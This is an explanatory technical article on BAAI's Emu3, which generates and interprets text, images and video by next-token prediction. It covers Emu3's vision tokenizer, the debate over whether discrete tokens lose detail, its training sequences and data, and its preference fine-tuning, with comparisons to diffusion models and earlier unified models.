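# Emu3: BAAI's multimodal model trained by next-token prediction

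## What Emu3 is and the methods it was meant to replace

Emu3 is a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns from data, and it takes in and produces text, images and video. It can write a description of the Brooklyn Bridge from a photograph, generate a picture or a five-second video from a caption, and continue a scene from two seconds of video.

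In 2024 developers normally built one kind of system to make pictures and another to interpret them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emu3*, used one network design for both jobs and trained it only to predict the next item in a sequence, as developers do with the language models behind chatbots. The preprint's subtitle, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", is the strongest version of its claim. According to the abstract, Emu3 surpasses two widely used systems, the image generator SDXL and the image interpreter LLaVA-1.6. In the introduction, however, Emu3 only "competes" with LLaVA-1.6.

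There are two claims here. The first is that, in 2024, a model that only predicts tokens can match systems built for single tasks. The second is that this method is a promising route to general multimodal intelligence, and that the specialised designs are no longer necessary. The first could be true and the second false if, for instance, a model matched the image generators of its year but cost too much to run, or its rivals improved faster.

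### Tokens, transformers and next-token prediction

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols. For text, the items are words and pieces of words, so "The boat is red" might become four tokens. For images, a separate network called a vision tokenizer replaces each small patch with an entry from a list of visual symbols. Two neighboring patches of clear sky, nearly the same blue, might both become symbol 20,114. The picture becomes a long row of numbers, which can go in the same sequence as the words of its caption.

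A transformer is the neural network design behind modern language models. It uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on other positions, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "cup". Attention works the same way on image tokens. When a model is generating a face, the position for the second eye can draw on the tokens of the first eye, so that the two match.

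Next-token prediction means giving a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. After "The boat is", a model might give "red" a probability of 0.1 and "purple" a probability of 0.001. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, a survey led by researchers at Alibaba, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

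loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

where x₁ to x_N are the tokens of a training sequence and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.11. To generate something new, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Researchers call a model that works this way autoregressive.

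The formula is the same whether a token represents a word or part of an image, so a single method could handle both. With the same objective, the model learns to generate images from training sequences that put the caption before the image tokens, and to describe images from sequences that put the caption after them.

### Diffusion models, which made the images

Most image and video generators of 2024 used diffusion. In training, random noise is added to a real image step by step until only noise remains. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, step t draws the new image from a normal distribution with mean √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} and variance β_t, where x_{t−1} is the image before the step and β_t sets how much noise the step adds. A network learns to estimate that noise, and its loss is the squared difference between the estimated and true noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a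 little at each step until a picture is left.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family, is based on the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image. Training a powerful model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes the three parts. A language model, such as the text half of CLIP, turns a prompt like "a red boat on a lake" into vectors. A second network starts from random numbers and denoises them step by step, guided by those vectors. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. Every step revises the whole picture at once, so the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of patches.

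Text is a poor fit for this procedure. A pixel that becomes slightly bluer is still a valid pixel, but no word lies a small random nudge away from "boat". *UniFork* (2025) traces much of the complexity of combined systems to this mismatch between continuous images and discrete language. Researchers have found a way around it, discrete diffusion, which corrupts tokens (typically by masking them) and trains a network to restore many of them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues list what it costs:

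- The loss covers only the masked tokens, whereas next-token training gets a signal from every token.
- Quality drops when the model fills in several tokens at once, which is the point of the exercise.
- There is no natural stop symbol, so the models cope badly with outputs of varying length.
- Most open versions run slower than autoregressive models, partly because they cannot reuse stored intermediate results in the same way.

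These are engineering problems and don't prove impossibility. The same survey cites two text models, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, as signs that parallel generation can be fast.

### Encoders joined to language models, which interpreted them

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them on a huge number of captioned images to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption, and distant vectors for mismatched pairs. The image network's features therefore already relate to language, and a developer can feed them to a language model.

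LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is the simplest example. A CLIP encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and one trainable matrix projects each vector into the word-vector space of the language model, Vicuna. Vicuna processes the projected vectors like extra words placed before the user's question, and answers in ordinary text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two training stages. First, the developers train only the projection on captioned images, keeping the encoder and language model fixed. Then they tune the projection and part of the language model on questions and answers about images, many of which GPT-4 wrote. This takes relatively little compute because the encoder and language model have already been trained.

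Such a system cannot generate images. It takes them in as continuous vectors but can only output text tokens. Running the encoder in reverse helps little, because CLIP's training rewards features that match a picture to its caption, not details like the exact texture of a lawn. The usual fix was to attach a diffusion model as an output stage, which brings back the second system. *Multi-modal Generative AI* (2024), a survey from the same month as the Emu3 preprint, argues that connecting ready-made parts saves resources but limits what the combined system can do, because each part models its own data independently.

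### Four earlier attempts at one model for both

BAAI had tried that fix itself. *Emu* (2023) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that joins a CLIP-type encoder, the language model LLaMA-13B and a Stable Diffusion decoder. The model predicts the next element of a sequence that mixes text and images. It picks each text token from a fixed list, but it represents images as continuous vectors rather than tokens, and training penalises the squared distance between each predicted vector and the correct one. The diffusion decoder then turns the predicted vectors into a picture.

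The Emu team had considered generating images piece by piece, row after row, but rejected the idea. They called it "counter-intuitive" because images are two-dimensional and people do not take them in as a sequence, and they added that it had not yet performed well. Within about a year, BAAI adopted almost exactly this approach in Emu3, which uses special tokens to mark the end of each row. Emu3's project lead, Xinlong Wang, was also the corresponding author of the Emu paper.

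In between came Emu2, from Sun, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners*. It grew to 37 billion parameters and had a simpler link between encoder and language model, but it kept the overall plan, now with SDXL as the decoder for images. The team also fine-tuned it into two separate models, Emu2-Chat for answering questions and Emu2-Gen for making pictures. (Emu3 has a similar split in its last stage of training.)

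Meta's researchers instead turned images into tokens. *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced CM3Leon (pronounced "Chameleon", though a different model later took that name). CM3Leon's 7-billion-parameter version represents a 256×256 image as 1,024 tokens and learns with a standard next-token loss. It scored 10.82 on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), against 12.60 for Stable Diffusion. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. With two related documents retrieved as extra context for each prompt, CM3Leon scored 4.88, a record at the time. The team improved these scores by generating eight images per prompt and using a CLIP model to choose the best.

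CM3Leon was weaker at answering questions about images. On VQA2, which tests questions about photographs, it scored 47.6% against 51.8% for Flamingo-9B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. On OKVQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, it scored 23.8% against Flamingo's 44.7%. It scored higher than Flamingo on VizWiz, another set of image questions, by 37.6% to 28.8%. Some of the deficit may come from the data, since CM3Leon was trained on about 3 billion text tokens and Flamingo on 100 billion.

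Chameleon, which Meta published in May 2024, is the model most similar to Emu3. Lee, Golden and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, describe it as one transformer that Meta trained from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and code. They also found that working token by token was slow. Chameleon took about 3 seconds to generate a 30-token caption and about 160 seconds to generate one image of 1,024 tokens, partly because the model runs twice at every step when it generates an image. The team then optimised the software, which made the models in their study 3.88 times faster on average. CM3Leon was also slow, though less so. It took 11.8 seconds to generate a 256×256 image, while latent diffusion with 50 steps took 3.7 seconds to generate one with four times as many pixels. *Can Unified Generation and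 Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) still names slow generation as a drawback of the approach.

Wang and colleagues criticised Emu and Emu2 for only connecting a language model to a diffusion model. They said the token-based models, which avoided this, had failed to match specialised systems. The scores they collected support this claim for Chameleon. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, colours and counts in the prompt, Chameleon scored 0.39 and SDXL 0.55. On VQAv2 (the same test as VQA2), the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon scored 69.6 and the far smaller LLaVA-1.6 scored 81.8, although LLaVA-1.6 had trained on images from that test's training set.

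The preprint goes further and ranks all these models behind the specialised ones in both generation and interpretation, which is too sweeping. Emu2-Chat scored 84.9 on VQAv2, above LLaVA-1.6, though it had about five times the parameters and the same advantage from the training set. CM3Leon had beaten Stable Diffusion on FID. Before Emu3, nobody had shown a purely token-based model that was competitive at both tasks, let alone at video too.

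### BAAI's bet and the timeline

BAAI began work on Emu3 in February 2024 with a team of about 50, three months before Chameleon appeared, so it chose its approach without that precedent. Its reasons were largely simplicity and scale. Hua (2024), in *原生多模态世界模型Emu3发布*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, who argued that Emu3 could let the industry converge on one technical route for its computing infrastructure and that a simple architecture would be easier to turn into products. On the technical side, Wang and colleagues argue that once everything is a token, the methods used to enlarge and refine language models also work for images and video.

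In *Transfusion* (August 2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained single transformers that predict text tokens but generate images by diffusion. They reported that this hybrid scaled significantly better than a language model trained on discrete image tokens, the design BAAI had picked.

The Emu3 preprint is dated 27 September 2024 on its Hugging Face page. BAAI released the model on 21 October, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024). Its successor, described in *Emu3.5* (2025), came out in October 2025, and *Nature* published the Emu3 paper in early 2026. In October 2026, *DiFuse* (2026) still sorted models that both interpret and generate images into token-based, diffusion-centred and hybrid designs, and placed Emu3 and Chameleon in the token-based group.

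### What could count as evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on BAAI's claim, and they differ a good deal in what they could establish.

- Benchmark scores can show that Emu3 reaches the level of a particular rival on a particular task. Much depends on which rival: SDXL dates from 2023.
- Human ratings can pick up qualities that automatic scores miss, such as whether a picture looks good. They are only as reliable as the panel, and it matters who ran it.
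- Controlled experiments train two models on the same data with the same computing power and change only the method. Finished products differ in too many ways at once to isolate the method, so this is the most direct test of whether next-token prediction itself is as good as diffusion. The *Transfusion* comparison is of this type.
- Robot tests can show whether the method extends to actions, which neither image generators nor image interpreters were built to produce.
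- BAAI's later models can show whether the method kept improving at larger scale, and whether BAAI had to add other techniques to make it practical.
- Other laboratories' designs are indirect evidence. Companies with money at stake have reason to choose well, but they also choose what their existing tools and staff make easy.
- Publication in *Nature* means that outside reviewers examined the work and found it sound and important enough to print. Peer review cannot settle whether the method will displace its rivals.

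## How images and video are turned into tokens

Emu3's transformer processes only tokens. A vision tokenizer converts images and video into these tokens and converts the transformer's visual output back into pixels. Any detail the tokens cannot record is therefore unavailable for either understanding or generating images and video. BAAI built the tokenizer by extending SBER-MoVQGAN, an open-source image tokenizer, to video.

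### From pixels to tokens and back

The tokenizer's encoder, a network that passes small filters over an image, shrinks it by a factor of eight in each direction. A 512×512-pixel photograph becomes a 64×64 grid of vectors (short lists of numbers), each summarising roughly one 8×8 block of pixels.

The tokenizer then compares each vector with its codebook, a list of 32,768 vectors learned in training, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. Zheng, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *MoVQ*, introduced the design behind BAAI's tokenizer. In essence, their rule is

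token = the k for which ‖ẑ − z_k‖ is smallest

where ẑ is the encoder's vector and z_k is entry k of the codebook. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each. An encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) lies 0.22 away from the entry (1.0, 0.0) and 0.81 away from the entry (0.5, 0.9), so it gets the first entry's number. A patch with the output (1.1, 0.1) gets the same number, and the difference between the two patches disappears. This step is vector quantisation.

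The decoder looks up the codebook vector for each token and expands the grid back into pixels. Zheng and colleagues noticed a flaw in earlier decoders: where neighbouring patches share a token, the decoder paints the same texture again and again, which leaves a visible repeating pattern. Their decoder instead adjusts its intermediate values F at each position:

new F = γ(z_q) · (F − μ)/σ + β(z_q)

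Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of F, z_q is the codebook vector at that position, and γ and β are small learned functions that set a scale and a shift. The adjustment lets the same token produce different textures in different places.

For video, BAAI added two layers with 3D convolutions to both the encoder and the decoder. An ordinary image filter covers a small square of one frame, while a 3D filter also covers the frames before and after it. This lets the tokenizer merge four frames into one 64×64 grid of tokens, so a four-frame clip takes 4,096 tokens, the same as one still image.

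### What the tokenizer learns to preserve

BAAI trained the encoder, codebook and decoder together on a set of high-resolution images and a set of videos. The *Emu3* preprint lists four losses:

- The L2 loss is the squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels. Used alone, it tends to give blurry pictures. If the tokens don't fix where each blade of grass lies, an average green is the safest guess.
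- The perceptual loss, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a network already trained on images and compares the features inside it. It tolerates small pixel errors if the texture looks right.
- The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. The tokenizer's loss falls when it fools that network, which pushes it towards sharp results.
- The commitment loss is the squared distance between the encoder's vector and its codebook entry, with the entry held fixed. It keeps the encoder's outputs close to vectors that the codebook actually contains.

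None of these losses involves language, and none directly trains the tokenizer to give similar tokens to two photographs of the same dog.

### The arithmetic

A 512×512 image becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Each token is one of 32,768 codebook entries, so it takes 15 bits (2¹⁵ = 32,768), and the whole image takes 61,440 bits, or about 7.7 kilobytes. The raw pixels take 512 × 512 × 3 bytes, or about 786 kilobytes, so the tokens are about 100 times smaller. In video, four frames share one grid of tokens, so the tokens are about 400 times smaller than the raw pixels.

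Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, which the tokenizer reduces to 30 grids. Each grid has 4,096 tokens, for a total of 122,880. Emu3's context, the longest sequence it can handle, is 131,072 tokens. If one marker token ends each row and another ends each grid, the markers add 1,950 tokens, leaving about 6,200 for the caption and everything else. Without the fourfold compression in time, the same context would hold little more than one second of video.

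Doubling the patch width to 16 pixels, as BAAI later did in *Emu3.5*, cuts the number of tokens to a quarter, but each token then covers four times the area.

### How much survives

BAAI tested the tokenizer on 3,172 videos from Pexels, a stock-footage site, by reconstructing five seconds of each video and comparing eight sampled frames with the originals.

| Resolution | PSNR (dB), higher is better | SSIM, higher is better | LPIPS, lower is better |
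|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 21.71 | 0.630 | 0.099 |
| 256×256 | 21.59 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| 512×512 | 22.69 | 0.690 | 0.112 |
| 720×720 | 24.30 | 0.771 | 0.110 |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error) for pixel values from 0 to 255. A score of 24.30 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 16 levels out of 255, and 21.59 dB to about 21 levels. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS is the perceptual loss, used here as a score.

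PSNR and SSIM are best at 720×720, probably because each 8×8 block then covers a smaller piece of the scene. LPIPS hardly changes above 256×256. The scores are hard to judge because BAAI gives no other tokenizer's results on these videos. Two of the three metrics are also close to the tokenizer's training objectives, since its losses included LPIPS and an L2 loss, which uses the same squared error as PSNR.

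*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, tested Emu3's tokenizer on 350 still images, including photographs, documents, charts and medical scans, and found better figures than BAAI's. The tokenizer scored 26.70 dB on PSNR, 0.806 on SSIM and 0.075 on LPIPS. The test images differ from BAAI's, but some of the gap may arise because still images avoid compression across time. The coarser Emu3.5 tokenizer scored 2.7 dB lower on average and lost the most on charts, medical images and documents.

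### Small text and faces

All three metrics average over the whole picture, so a garbled street sign barely changes them. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, built a test for this kind of damage. They collected 6,000 images containing about 76,000 words that a text-recognition model could read correctly, passed the images through various tokenizers and ran the recognition model again. A word counts only if every letter is right, including its case. They did not test Emu3's tokenizer, but they tested others that also output tokens and shrink images by the same factor of eight. For comparison, they included the encoders of diffusion models, which keep continuous vectors and skip the codebook. These are some of the results at 512×512:

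| Tokenizer and shrink factor | Output | Small words read correctly | Average over word sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (image only resized) | pixels | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, 8× | continuous | 70.3% | 87.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 8× | continuous | 56.6% | 81.8% |
| Open-MAGVIT2, 8× | tokens | 20.7% | 60.6% |
| SDXL, 8× | continuous | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| LlamaGen, 8× | tokens | 12.1% | 52.6% |
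| Open-MAGVIT2, 16× | tokens | 1.4% | 21.7% |

Small text is mostly lost in the token-based systems, but it is also lost in SDXL, Emu3's main rival, so continuous vectors don't guarantee legible text. The newer continuous encoders do much better, though, and faces show a similar pattern. At 256×256, the similarity between original and reconstructed faces (1 is a perfect match) was 0.48 for Open-MAGVIT2 at 8×, 0.42 for SDXL and 0.76 for FLUX.

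Discretisation makes a tokenizer preserve text and faces less well, even when the rest of the design stays the same. The comparison that best isolates this effect uses video and Cosmos, a family of tokenizers with discrete and continuous versions of the same architecture, both with Emu3's compression of 4×8×8. In videos with a shorter side of 256 pixels, the recognition model read 30% of words after the discrete version and 45% after the continuous one. Face similarity was 0.52 and 0.69 respectively.

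Wu and colleagues also found that the usual metrics can rank tokenizers wrongly. At 256×256, a tokenizer called UniTok had a lower PSNR than SDXL's encoder (21.15 against 22.52 dB) but left more words legible (45% against 34%). The tokenizer in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) beats Emu3.5's by 3.49 dB, but both still alter some fine details and small characters.

Emu3's poor lettering probably has more to do with its training data than with its tokenizer. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) had several token-based models write out paragraphs of up to 300 characters on a blank background. Emu3's text matched the requested text by only 17.8%, the lowest score in the comparison. A model that the same team trained with LlamaGen's 16× tokenizer scored 79.9%, although that tokenizer preserves text much less well than 8× designs do. The team had included synthetic pictures of text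 in its training data, whereas BAAI had removed video clips with a lot of text and some of the text-heavy images. On generated faces, Emu3 had the highest quality score of the group.

### The dispute over discrete tokens

The main objection to Emu3's design is that converting images and video into discrete tokens loses information. Each token can only point to one of a fixed number of entries, so continuous values have to be rounded, and the transformer cannot recover what the rounding removed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this error compounds as the model processes the tokens. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey, finds that discrete tokens suit language models but tend to lose details needed for close visual reasoning. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which defends discrete tokens, says the prevailing view is that they have an "intrinsic performance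 ceiling".

Another objection is that a tokenizer like Emu3's could be a poor basis for interpreting images even if it lost nothing visible. CLIP-type encoders learn what a picture shows and neglect exact textures. A tokenizer like Emu3's does the opposite, so the transformer has to learn what the tokens mean.

#### Is the loss inherent?

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, tested the first objection directly. They point out that a digital photograph is itself a finite string of bits, so being discrete cannot be the problem. What should matter is how many useful bits the tokens carry. With L codebooks of C entries each, the number of bits per patch is

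B = L · log₂ C

Doubling the size of a codebook adds one bit per patch, while adding a second codebook of the same size doubles the number of bits per patch. Enlarging a single codebook like Emu3's is therefore an inefficient way to add capacity.

In their experiment, they discretised the features of a pretrained image encoder in several ways and trained a small language model on each version. One codebook of 16,384 entries (14 bits per patch) gave an average score of 51.2 on eight benchmarks of image interpretation. Eight codebooks (112 bits), each encoding what the previous ones had missed, gave 64.0. They then kept only every second codebook, dropping the first, which carries the coarse outline of each vector. The reconstruction error was now about nine times that of the single codebook, but the average score was still 60.7. The score could stay high despite the larger error because the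 language model never uses the reconstructed vectors. It receives the token numbers and learns its own meaning for each.

With the usual kinds of codebooks, adding more than eight helped little because each new one had less left to record. Zou and colleagues therefore gave every codebook its own view of the whole vector, and with 16 codebooks they matched the continuous features. Their full-size model scored 59.2% higher than Emu3's chat version on an average of nine metrics. That margin is weak evidence about the tokenizers alone, because their model also started from Qwen3-8B, a strong pretrained language model, whereas BAAI trained Emu3 from scratch.

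The result weakens the claim that discrete tokens have a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't vindicate Emu3's tokenizer. Zou and colleagues' tokens reproduce an encoder's features, not pixels, and the tests cover only interpretation. Using many codebooks also complicates generation, because the model must predict several tokens for every patch. Xu and colleagues chose a tokenizer with one codebook for their audio because it gives a single flat sequence, like text.

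Better training can also preserve more information without adding bits. Yue and colleagues argue that the standard losses neglect text and faces, which usually fill a small part of the picture. They added losses that compare only those regions, using text-recognition and face-recognition networks. With a 16× tokenizer and a codebook of 16,384 entries, the share of words read correctly rose from 31% to 53%, while PSNR on ordinary images stayed almost the same. Emu3.5's tokenizer, with a codebook eight times as large, reached 42%. In a smaller experiment, applying the new losses to the decoder alone brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from the information stored in the tokens.

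The nearest-entry rule doesn't always give the best tokens. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) changed only how twelve already trained tokenizers choose tokens from the codebook. The FID between real and reconstructed images fell by 11–42% for eleven of them and rose by 10% for the other. Some of the loss that people attribute to discrete tokens therefore comes from how developers train and use them.

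#### Can one tokenizer serve both jobs?

*TokenFlow* (2024) was an early attempt to combine the two kinds of information, using a pair of codebooks. In *AToken*, a more ambitious attempt, Lu, Song and colleagues at Apple started from SigLIP2, a CLIP-type encoder, and trained it to rebuild images, videos and 3D objects while keeping its features aligned with text. They made a continuous version and a discrete one. The discrete version has eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, so it uses 96 bits for each 16×16 patch of an image, compared with 60 bits in Emu3.

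On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, AToken's discrete version reconstructed images less accurately than its continuous version (27.00 dB against 29.72 dB). Both classified 82.2% of the images correctly without training on the task, close to the 83.4% of SigLIP2 itself. However, AToken takes the features used for classification from before the quantisation step. The equal scores therefore show that one encoder can support both reconstruction and classification, but not that the discrete tokens themselves carry the meaning. When Lu and colleagues connected AToken to a language model, they used the continuous version. They tested interpretation and generation separately and left a combined model to future work.

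*Kelix Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, answers both objections more directly. It describes a single model that uses discrete tokens throughout, matches models with continuous features at interpreting images, and is competitive at generating images.

AToken and the model of Zou and colleagues both build on a pretrained image encoder, the component that Emu3 was meant to make unnecessary. They are therefore stronger evidence for BAAI's argument for discrete tokens than for its argument for learning everything from pixels.

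Some evidence favours simpler tokens. Xu and colleagues describe a controlled study in which a 3-billion-parameter language model first learned to predict image tokens without captions, then learned from captioned images. With about 57 billion image tokens in the first stage, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.54 on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on DocVQA, which asks questions about documents. Discrete tokens make the first stage easy because the model can predict them exactly as it predicts words. However, the study used Emu3.5's tokenizer, which BAAI had trained partly to imitate the features of SigLIP, another CLIP-type encoder.

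## How one transformer is trained and used on all three media

Once the tokenizer has turned pictures and video into tokens, BAAI can train Emu3 much like a language model. Most of what is new is how BAAI arranges the tokens into sequences.

### A training sequence

Suppose the training set contains a 512×512 photograph with the caption "A red boat on a calm lake at dawn". In the format that the *Emu3* preprint sets out, it becomes one sequence:

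| Part | In this example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the document | | 1 |
| Caption | A red boat on a calm lake at dawn | about 9 |
| Marker for the start of visual material | | 1 |
| Size, written as ordinary text | 64×64 | about 5 |
| Marker for the start of the vision tokens | | 1 |
| Vision tokens | 64 rows of 64 | 4,096 |
| Row-end markers | one after each row | 64 |
| Frame-end marker | | 1 |
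| Marker for the end of visual material | | 1 |
| Marker for the end of the document | | 1 |

In the prompt-building code that BAAI (2024) published with the model, an image's size is its height and width in tokens, not pixels. The size comes before the first image token, so the model can use it to determine the length of each row. Users can get a wide picture by changing these numbers. For a video, the text also gives the frame rate and duration, and a frame-end marker follows each frame's grid of tokens.

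In this order, the sequence teaches the model to draw. When it predicts the patches of the boat, the word "red" is already in the context, and using that word lowers the loss. To teach the model to describe pictures, BAAI moves the caption of some examples to a place after the end of the visual material. The model then has all 4,096 vision tokens in its context when it predicts the word "boat". The training method is exactly the same, because the two orders are two ways of splitting one probability:

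p(caption, image) = p(caption) · p(image | caption) = p(image) · p(caption | image)

The factor p(image | caption) corresponds to image generation, and p(caption | image) corresponds to image description. BAAI reordered only "a portion" of the data and does not say how large that portion was.

### The transformer

Emu3 keeps the design of Llama 2, Meta's language model, with small changes. The main one is a larger vocabulary of 184,622 tokens, made up of 151,854 text and special tokens and 32,768 vision tokens, one for each entry in the tokenizer's codebook. The model has 32 layers and passes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token from one layer to the next.

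A lookup table gives each token its first vector, and a second table turns the last layer's vector into 184,622 scores, one for each possible next token. Hugging Face's documentation for *Emu3* lists these as two separate tables. Multiplying out the published dimensions gives a total of about 8.5 billion parameters. The rows for vision tokens in both tables account for about 268 million of these, or 3%, and text and images share the rest. Emu3 has no image encoder and no separate layers for vision.

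The transformer numbers positions in a single sequence, as it would for text. In a picture 64 tokens wide, the patch directly below another one comes 65 positions later, because a marker token ends each row. The design doesn't encode that these two patches touch, so the model has to learn this from examples. Each token can also attend only to earlier tokens. Emu3 therefore generates the sky at the top of a picture before the lake below it and, unlike a diffusion model, cannot change the sky afterwards.

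Long sequences also take a lot of memory. A transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Each layer of Emu3 has 32 attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel), and every four heads share one set of keys and values. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a full context of 131,072 tokens take about 17 GB. Without sharing, they would take about 69 GB, most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

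### The loss

BAAI trained Emu3 with the usual next-token loss, except that vision tokens count half:

loss = −[w₁ · log p(x₁) + w₂ · log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + w_N · log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

where w is 0.5 for a vision token and 1 for any other token. The reason is that images are so long. A detailed caption of 150 tokens makes up only 3.5% of a sequence that also contains 4,096 vision tokens. With equal weights, nearly all of the training signal would come from predicting patches, and the model might learn language poorly.

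Halving the weight on vision tokens raises the caption's share of the loss only to about 7%, so vision still dominates any sequence with an image. The model presumably learned much of its language from the text-only documents that BAAI also included. The preprint reports no trials with other weights, and 0.5 looks like a practical choice rather than a measured optimum.

### Training data and captions

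For text, BAAI reused the Chinese and English data of Aquila, its earlier family of language models. The images came from open web collections, in-house sources and other AI systems. BAAI dropped images smaller than 512×512 pixels, scored the rest with an automatic predictor of visual appeal, and kept those that scored at least 5.5. It also kept lower-scoring images that had little text and more than one colour. Because these filters tend to select attractive pictures with few words, BAAI added millions of charts, tables and text-rich images to train the model to interpret images.

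Video went through four steps:

1. Software split each video into scenes at cuts and fades.
2. A text detector removed clips with too much writing on screen.
3. BAAI measured how far pixels moved between frames, relative to the clip's shorter side, and removed clips with almost no motion or extreme motion.
4. The appeal predictor scored three frames of each clip. If the lowest score was below 5, BAAI discarded the clip.

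Captions on the web are often short or wrong, so BAAI generated new ones. It had GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, write detailed descriptions of about a million images, then fine-tuned a 17-billion-parameter version of Emu2 on these descriptions and used it to caption the whole image set. For video, GPT-4V described each clip's content and motion from eight frames, and people corrected some of the descriptions. BAAI then trained a video captioner on the results. The captioner worked from 12 frames for clips shorter than 20 seconds. BAAI cut longer clips into pieces of 10 to 20 seconds and captioned each piece.

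The captions weaken the claim that Emu3 does without encoders. Emu3 learned the link between words and pictures largely from captions written by Emu2, which contains a CLIP-type image encoder. GPT-4V's knowledge also reached Emu3 through captions. The finished network runs without CLIP, as BAAI claims, but Emu3 doesn't show that a developer could have reached the same level without encoder-based models anywhere in the process. The long captions also affected the model's behaviour. According to the preprint, it does better with detailed prompts than with short ones.

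### Two stages of pre-training

BAAI trained Emu3 from random weights, not from an existing language model. In the first stage it trained on text and images only, with a context of 5,120 tokens. One 512×512 image and its markers take up about 4,170 of these, which leaves about 950 for the caption. In the second stage BAAI added video and extended the context to 131,072 tokens, enough for a five-second clip or about 30 images. The training software packs images together without splitting any.

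BAAI probably trained the model on images before video because their shorter sequences require less computation. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a sequence 25.6 times as long involves about 655 times as many comparisons, or about 26 times as many per token. Even with this order, BAAI had to divide single sequences among several GPUs. In both stages, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 5×10⁻⁵ and fell gradually to zero.

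The preprint gives neither the total number of training tokens nor the computing power used, so it is hard to say whether training Emu3 took more computation than training the two specialised systems it was meant to replace.

### Post-training for generation

After pre-training, BAAI adapted the model for two purposes. For generation, it first fine-tuned the model on a smaller set of high-quality pictures and videos, choosing images by their average on three automatic scores designed to predict human preferences. The loss now covered only vision tokens, since the model no longer needed training in writing captions. BAAI also raised image resolution from about 512 to about 720 pixels a side, which nearly doubled the vision tokens in a square image, from 4,096 to 8,100.

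The next step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. BAAI built the pairs as follows:

1. It collected prompts from users and had the fine-tuned model generate 8 to 10 results for each.
2. Three people rated every result for visual appeal and for how well it matched the prompt.
3. The highest-scoring result became the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output.

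BAAI saved the tokens the model generated for each picture instead of tokenizing the finished picture again. Converting tokens to pixels and back can change the tokens slightly, so the model could have trained on a different picture from the one it generated.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method for language models. Developers had previously trained a separate reward model to imitate human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. For any reward r, the ideal result of that procedure has a known form:

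π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, π_ref is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

A common model of human choice holds that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, and the reward model drops out. What remains is a loss that uses only the model itself and its frozen starting copy:

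L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the preferred output becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

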